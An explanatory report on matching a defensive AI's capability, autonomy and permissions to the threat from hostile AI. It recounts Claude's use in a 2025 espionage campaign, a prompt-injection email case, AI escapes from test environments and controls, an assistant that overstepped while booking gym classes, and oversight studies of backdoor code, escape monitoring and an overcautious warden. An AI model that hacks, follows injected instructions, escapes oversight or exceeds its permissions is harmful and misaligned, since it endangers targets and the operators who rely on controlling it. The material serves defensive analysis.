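# Choosing how capable a defensive AI should be against a hostile one

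## What is being chosen, and why more strength is not always better

A defensive AI, or defender, is an AI system that people use to find and fix flaws in software, or to detect, contain and remove threats to computer systems. A hostile AI is one that attacks those systems. Many early defenders do one narrow job. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) gives the examples of bank models that flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds and email tools that catch phishing messages. Newer defenders are often agents, which are AI models that run in a loop, choose their own next step and act through software tools. The best of these can do work that used to take a team of specialists, so an organisation that wants one has to decide how capable it should be. A defender that is too weak loses to the attacker, but a stronger one can do more damage if it makes a mistake, if an attacker takes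 it over, or if it works against the people who run it.

### The campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which its model, Claude, was doing most of the hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, a programming tool built on the model, to target about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

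People chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and tried them on other machines, copied data, sorted it by intelligence value and documented everything for whoever took over next. Anthropic puts Claude's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90 per cent. It estimates that the operators had to step in at perhaps four to six points per campaign, for instance to approve the move from scouting to attack or to decide which data to take. In one sequence, from first scan to a foothold inside the network, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the theft of a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Across the two examples, the operator spent roughly one minute for every 18 to 30 minutes that Claude worked.

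Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret. The operators therefore had to check its claims, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks at the time.

Human review did little to hinder the attackers because they could pause whenever they liked, but a defender cannot pause the attack. At the peak of the campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals* reports a comparable figure from Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells automated defences: AI-driven attacks can issue one input every 1.4 seconds, while a human attacker typically takes 23.9. If an analyst needs ten minutes to read an alert and approve a response, a human intruder working at that rate can take about 25 more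 steps in the meantime, and an AI-driven one about 430.

Skilled people are also in short supply. Greg Davison spent a weekend in November taking calls from companies under AI-enabled attack, and the incident-response firms he rang for help were at capacity (Hogg, 2026, *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*).

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US Army Cyber Institute, concludes that network defenders must now react as fast as a language model produces text. It also argues that defence is harder to automate than attack, because one person can set up an automated attack with very little infrastructure, while automated defence takes integration, validation and coordination across a whole organisation.

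All this is a good reason to want a defender that acts quickly, but a weaker reason to want the most capable model on the market, since a simple program can disconnect a laptop in a second. Defenders can also exploit some weaknesses of AI attackers without a strong model. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reports research by the security firms Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity in which AI models often fell for decoys, and AI attacks were strongest at breaking in and weaker at the later stages.

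People directed the September campaign, whereas a rogue AI is a hostile AI that acts outside the control of its developers and users. Forvis Mazars' *When AI goes rogue* recounts one case, in which OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment in 2026 and hacked the AI repository Hugging Face. Anthropic could fall back on banning the spies' accounts and alerting the authorities, but a rogue AI running on computers it has taken over may have no account to ban, and there is nobody behind it for police or diplomats to pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times at the research organisation RAND, in which participants playing senior US security officials had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Whether people direct the attack matters less inside a single company's network, where an infected laptop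 needs disconnecting either way.

### Capability, autonomy, permissions and reach

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to isolate infected laptops, cutting them off from the network before the infection spreads. How "powerful" the agent is depends on four separate things.

| Term | Meaning | In the laptop example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the system can do if nothing stops it | How well it tells an infected laptop from a healthy one, and whatever else it could do with a computer |
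| Autonomy | How much it does without a person's approval | Whether it isolates a laptop at once or asks an analyst first |
| Permissions | The accounts, tools and systems that it may use | Whether its account covers staff laptops only, or the payroll servers too |
| Reach | How many systems one action, or one mistake, can affect | Whether a single command can cut off one laptop or all 5,000 |

The company can change one of these without changing the others. It could use a better model and still make it ask before every isolation. It could let the existing model act without asking at night, when no analyst is on duty, but limit it to isolating three laptops an hour.

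Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that autonomy need not rise with capability. For example, an agent that can only call a calculator, but does so all day with nobody watching, has high autonomy and hardly any power to act. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) compare a capable agent to an employee who could do a task alone but still needs approval. In their procedure, a capability assessment sets a ceiling on autonomy. The organisation then picks a level at or below that ceiling, according to how much harm the agent's actions could do, whether anyone can reverse them and who would answer for them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests, which makes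 it easy to mistake a high score for permission to act alone.

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the software security body OWASP, illustrates the separation with an assistant that summarises a user's email. The assistant receives a malicious message, obeys the instructions hidden in it, and forwards private correspondence to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this without changing the model, by using a mail tool with no sending function, giving the assistant a read-only login, or requiring the user to press "send".

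Choosing the strongest model and restricting it tightly would be enough only if these settings always held. The settings are software, and a strong defender may be very good at finding flaws in software. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that agents can potentially discover weaknesses in the controls around them and escape. The same restrictions may therefore hold a more capable model less securely, so capability is worth limiting even where permissions are tight.

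### Why a good defender could be a good attacker

When a system finds a flaw to fix, it has also found one that an attacker could use. Dotterrer and colleagues describe OpenAI's Aardvark, an agent that reads source code, identifies vulnerabilities, validates them in an isolated environment and writes patches. Defenders and attackers do the same work up through validation. The surest way to show that a flaw is real is to trigger it, and an input that triggers it is the beginning of an exploit, the code that uses a flaw to gain access.

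In its forecast of the cyber threat to 2027, the NCSC expects the most significant AI development to be in finding flaws and writing exploits for them, and expects AI tools to strengthen both defence and threat. The September campaign showed the same overlap. The attackers built little malware and relied mostly on open-source tools for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weak points. Anthropic argues that the abilities that made Claude useful to the spies also make it crucial for defence, and its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence. Because the same abilities serve both attack and defence, "defensive" describes only how a model is used.

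The overlap varies with the job, though. An agent that hunts for unknown flaws has many of the abilities an attacker needs to break in. Dotterrer and colleagues also describe defenders that learn by trial and error in simulated networks to pick containment actions or adjust firewall rules, and a thief would gain little from stealing one of these. They act quickly but cope poorly with networks unlike the ones they trained on.

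### The rule, and what counts as risk

The rule is to choose the system that adds the least risk among those that meet a required chance of success. A "system" here means a model together with its autonomy, permissions and reach, because the same model can be fairly safe under one set of limits and dangerous under another.

Suppose a company wants a 90 per cent chance of containing an intrusion before it reaches the customer database. In tests, system A succeeds 80 per cent of the time, B 93 per cent and C 97 per cent. This rules out A, even if it is harmless. The company then chooses whichever of B and C adds less risk, and C's higher success rate does not count in its favour. C may still be the safer system if its better judgement means that it disconnects far fewer healthy machines.

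Security engineers already follow a similar principle for tools and permissions, which OWASP advises developers to cut to "the minimum necessary". Extending it to capability is more contentious, because a failed defence is itself a harm, and the rule gives no credit for reducing that harm beyond the required level. Let *P* be a system's chance of success, *D* the damage if the defence fails, and *R* the expected damage that the defender itself adds. The expected total loss is then (1 − *P*)*D* + *R*, and C is the better choice whenever

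(*P*<sub>C</sub> − *P*<sub>B</sub>) × *D* > *R*<sub>C</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>.

With £50 million at stake, C's four points are worth £2 million. If C adds less than that in extra risk, the rule leads to the wrong choice. The rule is still practical because it needs only a usable estimate of *P*, which tests can give, and a judgement of which of two systems is riskier. Few organisations could put a price on the chance that their own defender turns on them. Where a breach would be catastrophic, the remedy is to set a higher required chance of success.

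A defender can create risk in three ways, the first of which is by making mistakes. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that a wrong defensive action can disrupt friendly systems or open gaps for an attacker. If the laptop agent mistook a routine software update for an infection, its reach would determine whether one person or the whole company lost a morning's work.

An attacker may also hijack or steal the defender. Hijacking is a particular worry because a defender has to read material that attackers wrote, such as their emails, their files and the traces they leave in logs. Prompt injection, the planting of text that an AI then follows as an instruction, works because language models take in commands and data as a single stream. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past twelve published defences with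 success rates above 90 per cent. A thief who steals the model gets its capability without the owner's approval steps, restricted accounts or cap on laptops per hour.

Last, a defender may act against its operators. Mild versions of this have already happened with ordinary assistants. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, discusses one that was asked to book gym classes. It altered the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not undo. A defender that behaved the same way and had an administrator's password could do far more harm, such as by switching off a service people need because it was hard to protect. The danger is greatest where the job seems to require both strength and wide reach. Vermeer (2025), writing for RAND on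 ways to stop a rogue AI, warns that a specialised AI built to hunt one down could introduce new risks.

Official advice is cautious. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance jointly advised organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out most defensive work, which involves sensitive systems. The Australian agency's later notice on AI agents in cyber defence is less restrictive. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, it advises introducing agents in stages and giving them more autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature.

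An organisation applying the rule has to start with the job, because the job determines which skills matter and how far they overlap with an attacker's. Next it estimates how strong a defender the job requires, tests candidates against that level and picks a model. It then decides what the model may do without asking and how far a mistake could spread. It has to check the model and its settings together for harmful behaviour, and if the attackers, the model or the job change, it returns to the earlier steps.

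## Deciding what the defender has to do

"Defend the network" is too broad a job to choose a model for. Finding a flaw in a program takes different skills from disconnecting a laptop, and an organisation may have months to find the flaw but only seconds to disconnect the laptop. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts the defensive uses of AI into hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and mitigating and responding to attacks. Response is worth splitting into containment, which stops an intruder from spreading, and removal, because containment is far more urgent.

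| Job | What success means | Rough time available | Offensive skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and fix flaws | The owner closes a flaw before anyone uses it, and the system still works | Weeks or months for an unknown flaw, hours for a public one | High for finding flaws, little for installing a ready-made fix |
| Detect intrusions | An alert comes while there is time to act, with few false alarms | Minutes to hours | Knowledge of what attacks look like |
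| Contain the intruder | The intruder can reach nothing more, and the business keeps running | Seconds to minutes | Little |
| Remove the intruder | The intruder has no way back, and clean systems are running again | Hours to weeks | Some, or a lot if the intruder is on someone else's computers |

### The four jobs

Finding and fixing flaws is the only one of these jobs that can prevent a break-in altogether. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculate how long it could take. They have in mind attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but the mathematics fits any fixed list of flaws. The owner searches in rounds. In each round, every open flaw has at least a chance *ε* of turning up, the owner repairs whatever turns up, and no later update undoes a repair. If there are *N* flaws at the start, the chance that any is still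 open after *t* rounds is at most

*N*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

If there are 100 flaws and each round of searching has a 5 per cent chance of finding any given one, the owner needs about 150 rounds to be 95 per cent sure of having closed them all. Ten times as many flaws would add only about 45 rounds, while doubling the chance of finding each flaw would roughly halve the number of rounds. A weaker model can therefore make up for lower skill by searching for longer, except with kinds of flaw it can never recognise, which stay open however often it runs.

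The time a defender has to fix a flaw depends on who else knows about it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites research from 2017 in which people took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working exploit. System owners can no longer count on that delay. In December 2026 the NCSC asked organisations to patch their internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Installing a supplier's patch that quickly takes organisation and testing, but no skill in attacking systems.

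A detector has to raise the alarm early enough for defenders to respond. In the espionage campaign of September 2025, Claude needed a few hours of work to gain a foothold, so a detector that took a day would have reported the break-in only after it was complete. A detector also has to avoid overwhelming analysts with false alarms. To do this, it needs to recognise the traces of an attack, which is easier than carrying one out.

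Containment has the tightest deadline, but simple programs can often meet it. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues against fighting AI with AI and points out that attacks were spreading at machine speed long ago. The ransomware WannaCry spread between computers without human help and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million of them. A fixed rule to cut off any laptop that suddenly contacts hundreds of others could respond to such an attack as fast as any AI model. Judgement matters more when the suspicious machine is a payment server, because disconnecting it could do more damage than the intrusion.

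Removal is less urgent once the intruder is contained, so people can usually check each step. It is hard to know when removal is complete, because the intruder may have copied passwords or left a second way in. An organisation with clean backups can often wipe the affected machines and rebuild them, which takes little offensive skill. Removing a rogue AI from computers that belong to somebody else would take much more offensive skill, as well as legal authority to access them.

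Good containment and removal cannot replace prevention. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, repairing systems faster shortens break-ins but does not make them less likely. Faster repair helps against an intruder who needs a week to do serious damage, but does little against one who copies the customer database in the first ten minutes.

Since the jobs need such different skills, one system need not do them all. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes a planned British system in which "red" agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents defend against threats in real time. A company could divide the work similarly on a small scale by running a strong flaw-finder on an isolated copy of its software, with no account on the live network, and letting a much simpler agent disconnect live machines. Neither agent would then have both an attacker's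 skills and control of the network, but somebody would still have to check the flaw-finder's patches before they went live.

### Advantages and handicaps

The owner of a network has several advantages that do not depend on the skill of its AI. The owner can read source code and settings that an outsider must guess at, though this is less of an advantage with open-source software, which anyone can read. Its logs record what the intruder does, if somebody turned them on and kept them. It controls the network, so it can take a service off the internet, put a barrier between two departments or plant decoys. It can also buy computing power openly and run many copies of a flaw-finding program for months before any attack begins.

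The defender's handicaps are less technical. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, opens with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political. An attacker needs an exploit for a flaw, but a defender with the fix ready may still need the finance department to accept an hour without its payment system.

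Chismon argues that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an exploit either works or fails, and automated tools handle such clear signals well. Defenders often have no such signal, since a quiet month may mean that the defences held or that nobody attacked. Mistakes also do the defender more harm, because it works on the live systems it is protecting. A patch can take down the VPN that staff use to work remotely, and a new firewall rule can stop a business function. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and answer for it. If a botched defence shuts down the company's IT, he writes, some board members will regard it as hardly better than an attack, and they will have someone to blame.

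This argument is strong for changes to live systems but much weaker for finding flaws in an isolated copy. There, the defender gets the same clear signal as an attacker and can't break anything in use. The argument also conflicts with the deadline for containment, since nobody has time to weigh an action that must happen within seconds. An organisation can avoid this conflict by approving a narrow class of actions in advance.

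The NCSC's framework helps defenders decide which actions to automate by judging the risk of each on its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one laptop affects one person, and an analyst can reverse it in a minute. Patching the VPN affects everyone who works remotely, and the result is harder to predict. Chismon advises starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. He considers making autonomous defensive actions safe enough an unsolved problem, and says organisations cannot yet rely on defensive agents, although the NCSC is building a national system out of them.

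### What happens when both sides invest more

A defender is also at a disadvantage because it must cover every opening, while an attacker needs only one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine how this disadvantage changes as both sides invest more. For software flaws, they conclude that extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

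Their model covers zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix them do not. Suppose that a system has *N* flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*, and each side's finds are random. The attacker finds min(*N*, *A*) flaws, and the share of these that the defender missed is (*N* − min(*N*, *D*))/*N*. The expected number of zero days is therefore

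min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender always make equal efforts to find them. When each finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero days, because the defender has probably missed most of what the attacker found. The expected number rises to 2.5 when each finds five, falls back to 1.6 when each finds eight, and reaches zero when each finds all ten.

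Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers an opening can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every opening.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at any one opening, and fails if it fails at all of them.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. A warship can fire only so many interceptors at once before they get in one another's way, so some missiles always get through. If both sides double the number they fire, the number of hits doubles too.

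The prediction for software also depends on strong assumptions. The simple model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, and the defender can approach full coverage only by finding flaws faster than they appear. AI may make this harder. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports a prediction that AI will lead to "a larger number of more complex products to defend". The model also assumes that each side finds flaws at random, which probably makes the defender's position look worse than it is. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may tend to find the same flaws, and the defender can fix any flaw that both sides find. Defenders therefore have some reason to search with the models that attackers are likely to use, even if they also have a better one.

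*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the "balance" can refer to cost, damage or difficulty, among other things, and doubts that it is very useful to ask which side it favours. An organisation choosing a defender can ask the narrower question of how close it can get to covering all the openings in its own systems. In the example, a defender that finds five of ten flaws leaves the attacker with 2.5 zero days. If the company first switches off half of its systems, and half of the flaws go with them, the same defender can find all five that remain, which gives the company full coverage without a better model.

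A company that buys most of its software also gets help from its suppliers. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in fixing a flaw, including the supplier, as one collective defender. The supplier may need a very strong flaw-finder, while its customers mainly need to install the patches promptly.

### How long a better model stays better

A supplier with a strong flaw-finder benefits most if attackers have only weaker ones. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that the companies that spend most on training AI can usually stay ahead, even as training gets cheaper. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because computing became cheaper and algorithms more efficient. Falling costs let more people afford a given level of performance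 (the access effect). They also let every developer get more performance for the same money (the performance effect), so by the time smaller developers can afford last year's best model, the biggest spenders have a better one.

The leading developers therefore tend to be the first to reach new abilities, including dangerous ones, and can use them for defence before they spread. They could, for example, find and fix flaws that weaker models will be able to exploit a few months later. According to KBY Technologies, AISI's reporting suggests that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the frontier. In roughly that time, suppliers have to find the flaws that a new model can reveal and write patches, and their customers have to install them.

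The lead can shrink when performance nears a ceiling, because extra spending then brings little improvement. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a better one would now be of little use. Diminishing returns have a similar effect. The lead is also smaller over a government than over a criminal gang, because a government can afford to train models much closer to the frontier. If a developer publishes its best model, the lead over everyone disappears, and a thief who steals the model also closes the gap.

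Even then, a leading developer can run more copies than a poorer attacker, and in a direct contest a small advantage may be enough to win. But Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields may favour attack so strongly that a better model is not enough. They give the example of a very good protein model, which may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a slightly weaker one.

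Another gap in the argument is that the attacker may be using the leading model. The spies of September 2025 used Claude, so a defender with the same model would have had no lead in capability. The value of a lead also depends on the job. It could help a great deal in finding unknown flaws, since many remain, but hardly at all in disconnecting a laptop.

### How far ordinary security measures can go

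The attacks that organisations faced in the autumn of 2026 took little ingenuity. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally meant for testing defences, which lets AI agents carry out attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The frameworks worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively, learned from failures at once and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools were already available to a typical attacker. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later frameworks might not be. It judged that best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

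This suggests that ordinary measures can lower the capability a defender needs, because each one removes part of the job. A company that removes a forgotten password from a public web page no longer needs an AI to notice someone using that password. With tested backups, it may be able to remove an intruder through a routine rebuild. These measures can also disrupt the business when they go wrong, but an attacker cannot turn a backup against its owner as it could a hijacked agent. Under the rule of adding the least risk, it makes sense to start with these measures and then choose a defender for the work that remains.

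The inference has limits because the NCSC can describe only attacks that somebody noticed, and noisy attacks on familiar weaknesses are the easiest to notice. Attackers who can get in through those weaknesses also have no reason to reveal their best methods, so the methods may change as organisations fix them. Best practice helps only organisations that follow it, and Infosecurity Magazine reports the NCSC's view that many do not.

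*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) shows more directly what ordinary measures may fail to stop. It describes attacks by three OpenAI models on a simulated company network. AISI gave the network strong security controls and left no deliberate way in, and the NCSC helped review the design. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, gave them no passwords and told them only the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and median cost as $168. At that price, the owner's larger computing budget does little to deter an attacker.

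The network was easier to attack than a well-run real one in some respects. It lacked the latest patches, AISI had turned off one of the Windows protections, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC cautioned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the NCSC's standards. It expects open-weight models to reach comparable skill during 2027.

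The most important limitation for choosing a defender is that no person or AI watched the network for intruders or responded to them, although individual machines had automated protection. Even the fastest run took more than five hours, which would give a simple containment agent ample time to act if something had raised the alarm. AISI did not test whether the models could avoid detection. The result therefore weakens the case for relying on prevention alone and makes good detection more important, but it does not show that every defender has to match the attacker's skill.

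Ordinary measures can also create work for a defender. Few companies have the staff to install patches within hours at any time of day, so patching may become a job for AI. That job depends much more on careful testing and a reliable way to undo bad patches than on skill at breaking into systems.

Suppose a company has 40 services on the internet. It takes 25 of them off the internet because nobody needs them there, and its staff can patch another 12 within hours. The other three run on old servers that the company cannot patch or replace until next year. The defender's job has narrowed from "defend the network" to noticing an intruder on any of those three servers and cutting that server off within five minutes, day or night, without interrupting payroll. The company can test whether a defender can do this, and it may not need one that can find unknown flaws.

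## Estimating how strong the defender must be

The company with three old servers knows what its defender has to do, but not how good the defender has to be at it, which depends on the attacker. A defender that catches every amateur may miss most attacks by a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. The company therefore has to estimate the margin, the difference in skill between defender and attacker at the task they contest, and work out the defender's chance of success at that margin.

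### From a margin to a chance of success

Chess has a standard way of doing this. Players earn an Elo score by winning and losing against one another, and the gap between two scores gives the chance that one player beats the other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, apply the method to contests between a guard, which is an AI that watches another AI and warns or intervenes, and an attacker that tries to get past it. The guard wins a single contest with probability

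1 / (1 + 10<sup>(attacker score − guard score)/400</sup>).

A guard that trails by 400 points wins about 9 per cent of the time, and an evenly matched guard wins half the time. A guard needs a lead of about 512 points to win 95 per cent of the time, and a lead of about 798, or about 287 more, to win 99 per cent of the time.

Few defenders face only one contest, so even a 99 per cent chance of winning each one can leave a large chance of losing at least once. If the contests are independent, the chance of winning them all is the chance of winning one raised to the power of the number of contests. For 100 contests at 99 per cent each, that is 37 per cent.

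| Guard's lead | Chance of winning one contest | Chance of winning 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 9% | Practically none |
| 0 | 50% | Practically none |
| 512 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 798 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,316 | 99.95% | 95% |

Attempts in a real contest are seldom independent. If an attacker tries the same trick a hundred times, a guard that stopped it the first time will probably stop it again, so its chance of stopping all hundred is higher than 37 per cent. An attacker that learns from each failure lowers that chance.

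The estimate also depends on what counts as a contest. Suppose an intruder needs ten steps to reach the customer database, and the guard has a 30 per cent chance of noticing each one. The guard is about 147 points behind at every step, yet it catches 97 per cent of intruders because it needs to notice only one of the ten steps. More steps help this guard, but they would hurt a defender that had to win at every step. If only the first five steps leave time to respond, the guard catches 83 per cent of intruders in time.

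### How general ability turns into skill at the job

Nobody publishes Elo scores for noticing intruders on old servers. A buyer can more easily find a model's general score, such as its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. Engels and colleagues use Arena ratings as a stand-in for general ability, and propose that skill at any one task depends on it in three stretches:

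- **A floor.** Below some level of general ability, a model can't do the task at all, and small improvements make no difference. A toddler never wins at chess, and nor does a slightly brighter toddler.
- **A slope.** Above that level, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed number of points at the task.
- **A ceiling.** At some point the model does the task as well as anyone can. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are otherwise.

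On the slope, if *g* is the model's general score and *g*<sub>1</sub> the score at which the floor ends,

task score = floor score + slope × (*g* − *g*<sub>1</sub>).

One test of the idea used a counting game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Each model wrote a program to play the game. The weak models' programs were all about equally bad. Among better models, the programs improved steadily with the model's ability until models found the winning strategy, and then the improvement stopped. Some of the weaker models did not fit this pattern.

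The slope determines how many more general points a guard needs for a given lead. If every 100 general points add 50 points of guarding skill, a guard that starts level with the attacker needs about 1,023 more general points to gain a 512-point lead. The fourteen models that Engels and colleagues list, from a small Llama model to the best GPT-4o of early 2025, spanned only 274 general points.

The attacker's score at the task also rises with general capability, at its own slope. Suppose that 100 more general points raise the attacker's task score by 100 points but the defender's by only 50. The defender then has to gain 200 general points for every 100 the attacker gains to keep up. An organisation in that position can't expect to solve the problem with better models, and would do better to change the task, for instance by taking the system off the internet. If the slopes were reversed, the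 defender would need only 50 general points for every 100 the attacker gains.

The ceiling matters most when the rule is to choose the system that adds the least risk, because a model more capable than it needs to be to reach the ceiling is no better at the job but may be more dangerous in the wrong hands. If the ceiling is below the required chance of success, no model is good enough, and the organisation has to narrow the job.

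### Four games between guards and attackers

Engels and colleagues measured these slopes in four games. They had the models play one another in both roles and scored each one separately as a guard and as an attacker.

| Game | What the guard does | Effect of more general ability | Guard's estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the one secret killer among them | Guards improve faster than attackers | 13.5% |
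| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden flaw that the attacker planted in a program | Attackers improve faster than guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping a fictional company, while another model narrates events | Guards improve, attackers hardly at all | 9.4% |

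A weak defender does badly in all four settings. Its success rate is higher in debate, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

The percentages also somewhat favor the guard, because they assume that it can work through intermediaries. A trusted guard vets a slightly stronger model, which then guards against one stronger still, and the whole chain fails if any link does. Engels and colleagues chose the number of links that gave the best result, so a guard facing the attacker directly would do no better and might do worse. The percentages are also extrapolations, since no two models in the study were 400 points apart, and they assume that neither side reaches a ceiling. The researchers' own summary of the work, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, adds that the guard's chances quickly fall to almost nothing beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

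Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to security work. Its slope for attackers is steep because the more capable attackers were better at writing backdoors that worked. A working backdoor from a strong model was no more likely to get past the reviewer than one from a weak model, and even the best attackers won only about half of their games against the weakest reviewers. A defender in this position would mainly face more attacks, not better-hidden ones. Real backdoors may be harder to spot because they can be spread over many files, whereas each of these was in a single short program.

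The games have other limits. The researchers instructed the models to play the villain, and a model that can describe a clever escape may be unable to carry one out. Arena ratings partly measure which answers people like. The most important limit is that none of the games is a network intrusion, in which the owner has logs and can shut the system down. The slopes are good evidence that the extra capability a defender needs for a given margin differs greatly from task to task, but an organisation should not apply any of the four slopes to its own network.

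### A weak guard that did well

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports a far better result for weak guards. It studies AI models that try to talk someone into a bad decision, such as hiring the weaker candidate or letting a coding assistant read every file on a computer.

Each simulated conversation involved three models. The adversary had a hidden goal and tried to persuade the target, which had to make the decision. The warden read the conversation but not the adversary's private reasoning. After each message, it either sent the target a private note or stayed silent, and it could not block anything. The researchers wrote 14 scenarios and ran them with seven families of models, taking a strong, a medium and a weak model from each. The adversary was always the strong model and the target the weak one, while the warden could be any of the three.

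Without a warden, the adversary succeeded in 34.7 per cent of conversations. That fell to 13.5 per cent with weak wardens, 12.8 per cent with middling ones and 10.8 per cent with strong ones. Weak wardens therefore reduced the adversary's success rate by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23.9 for strong ones. The difference between weak and strong wardens was small but statistically significant, while middling wardens were not clearly different from either.

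The researchers then tested the idea with 120 people. Each person worked through four scenarios with an AI assistant, which was hostile in two and honest in the other two. The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older, weaker model. Hostile assistants succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time without the warden and 30.4 per cent with it. The warden helped most with an investment decision, where the adversary's success fell by 45 points, and least with hiring, where it fell by 19 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

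The wardens also did harm, because they sometimes warned against honest assistants. When the assistant was honest, adding a warden lowered the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points, and by 14.8 points in the simulations. In the hiring scenario, the warden tended to mistake an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. The harm was not always serious, since people who refused a coding assistant access to a folder usually offered it the specific files it needed.

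Suppose spoiling a good decision does as much harm as preventing a manipulation does good. Based on the figures for people, the warden then does more good than harm only if at least one assistant in five is hostile. Few workplaces have so high a share of hostile assistants, so a warden this overcautious would suit only decisions where manipulation does much more harm than excessive caution.

### Why weakness mattered so little

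The Elo formula gives a rough idea of how little the stronger wardens added. On its own, the simulated target resisted about as often as a guard with a 110-point lead. Adding the weakest warden raised the lead by 213 points, to about 323, and replacing it with the strongest raised it by another 44, to about 367.

One likely reason is that the warden could see the whole attack. The adversary could influence the target only through its messages, and even a fairly modest model can spot false urgency or flattery in text. In terms of the three stretches, the floor for this task is low, and even the weak wardens were well above it.

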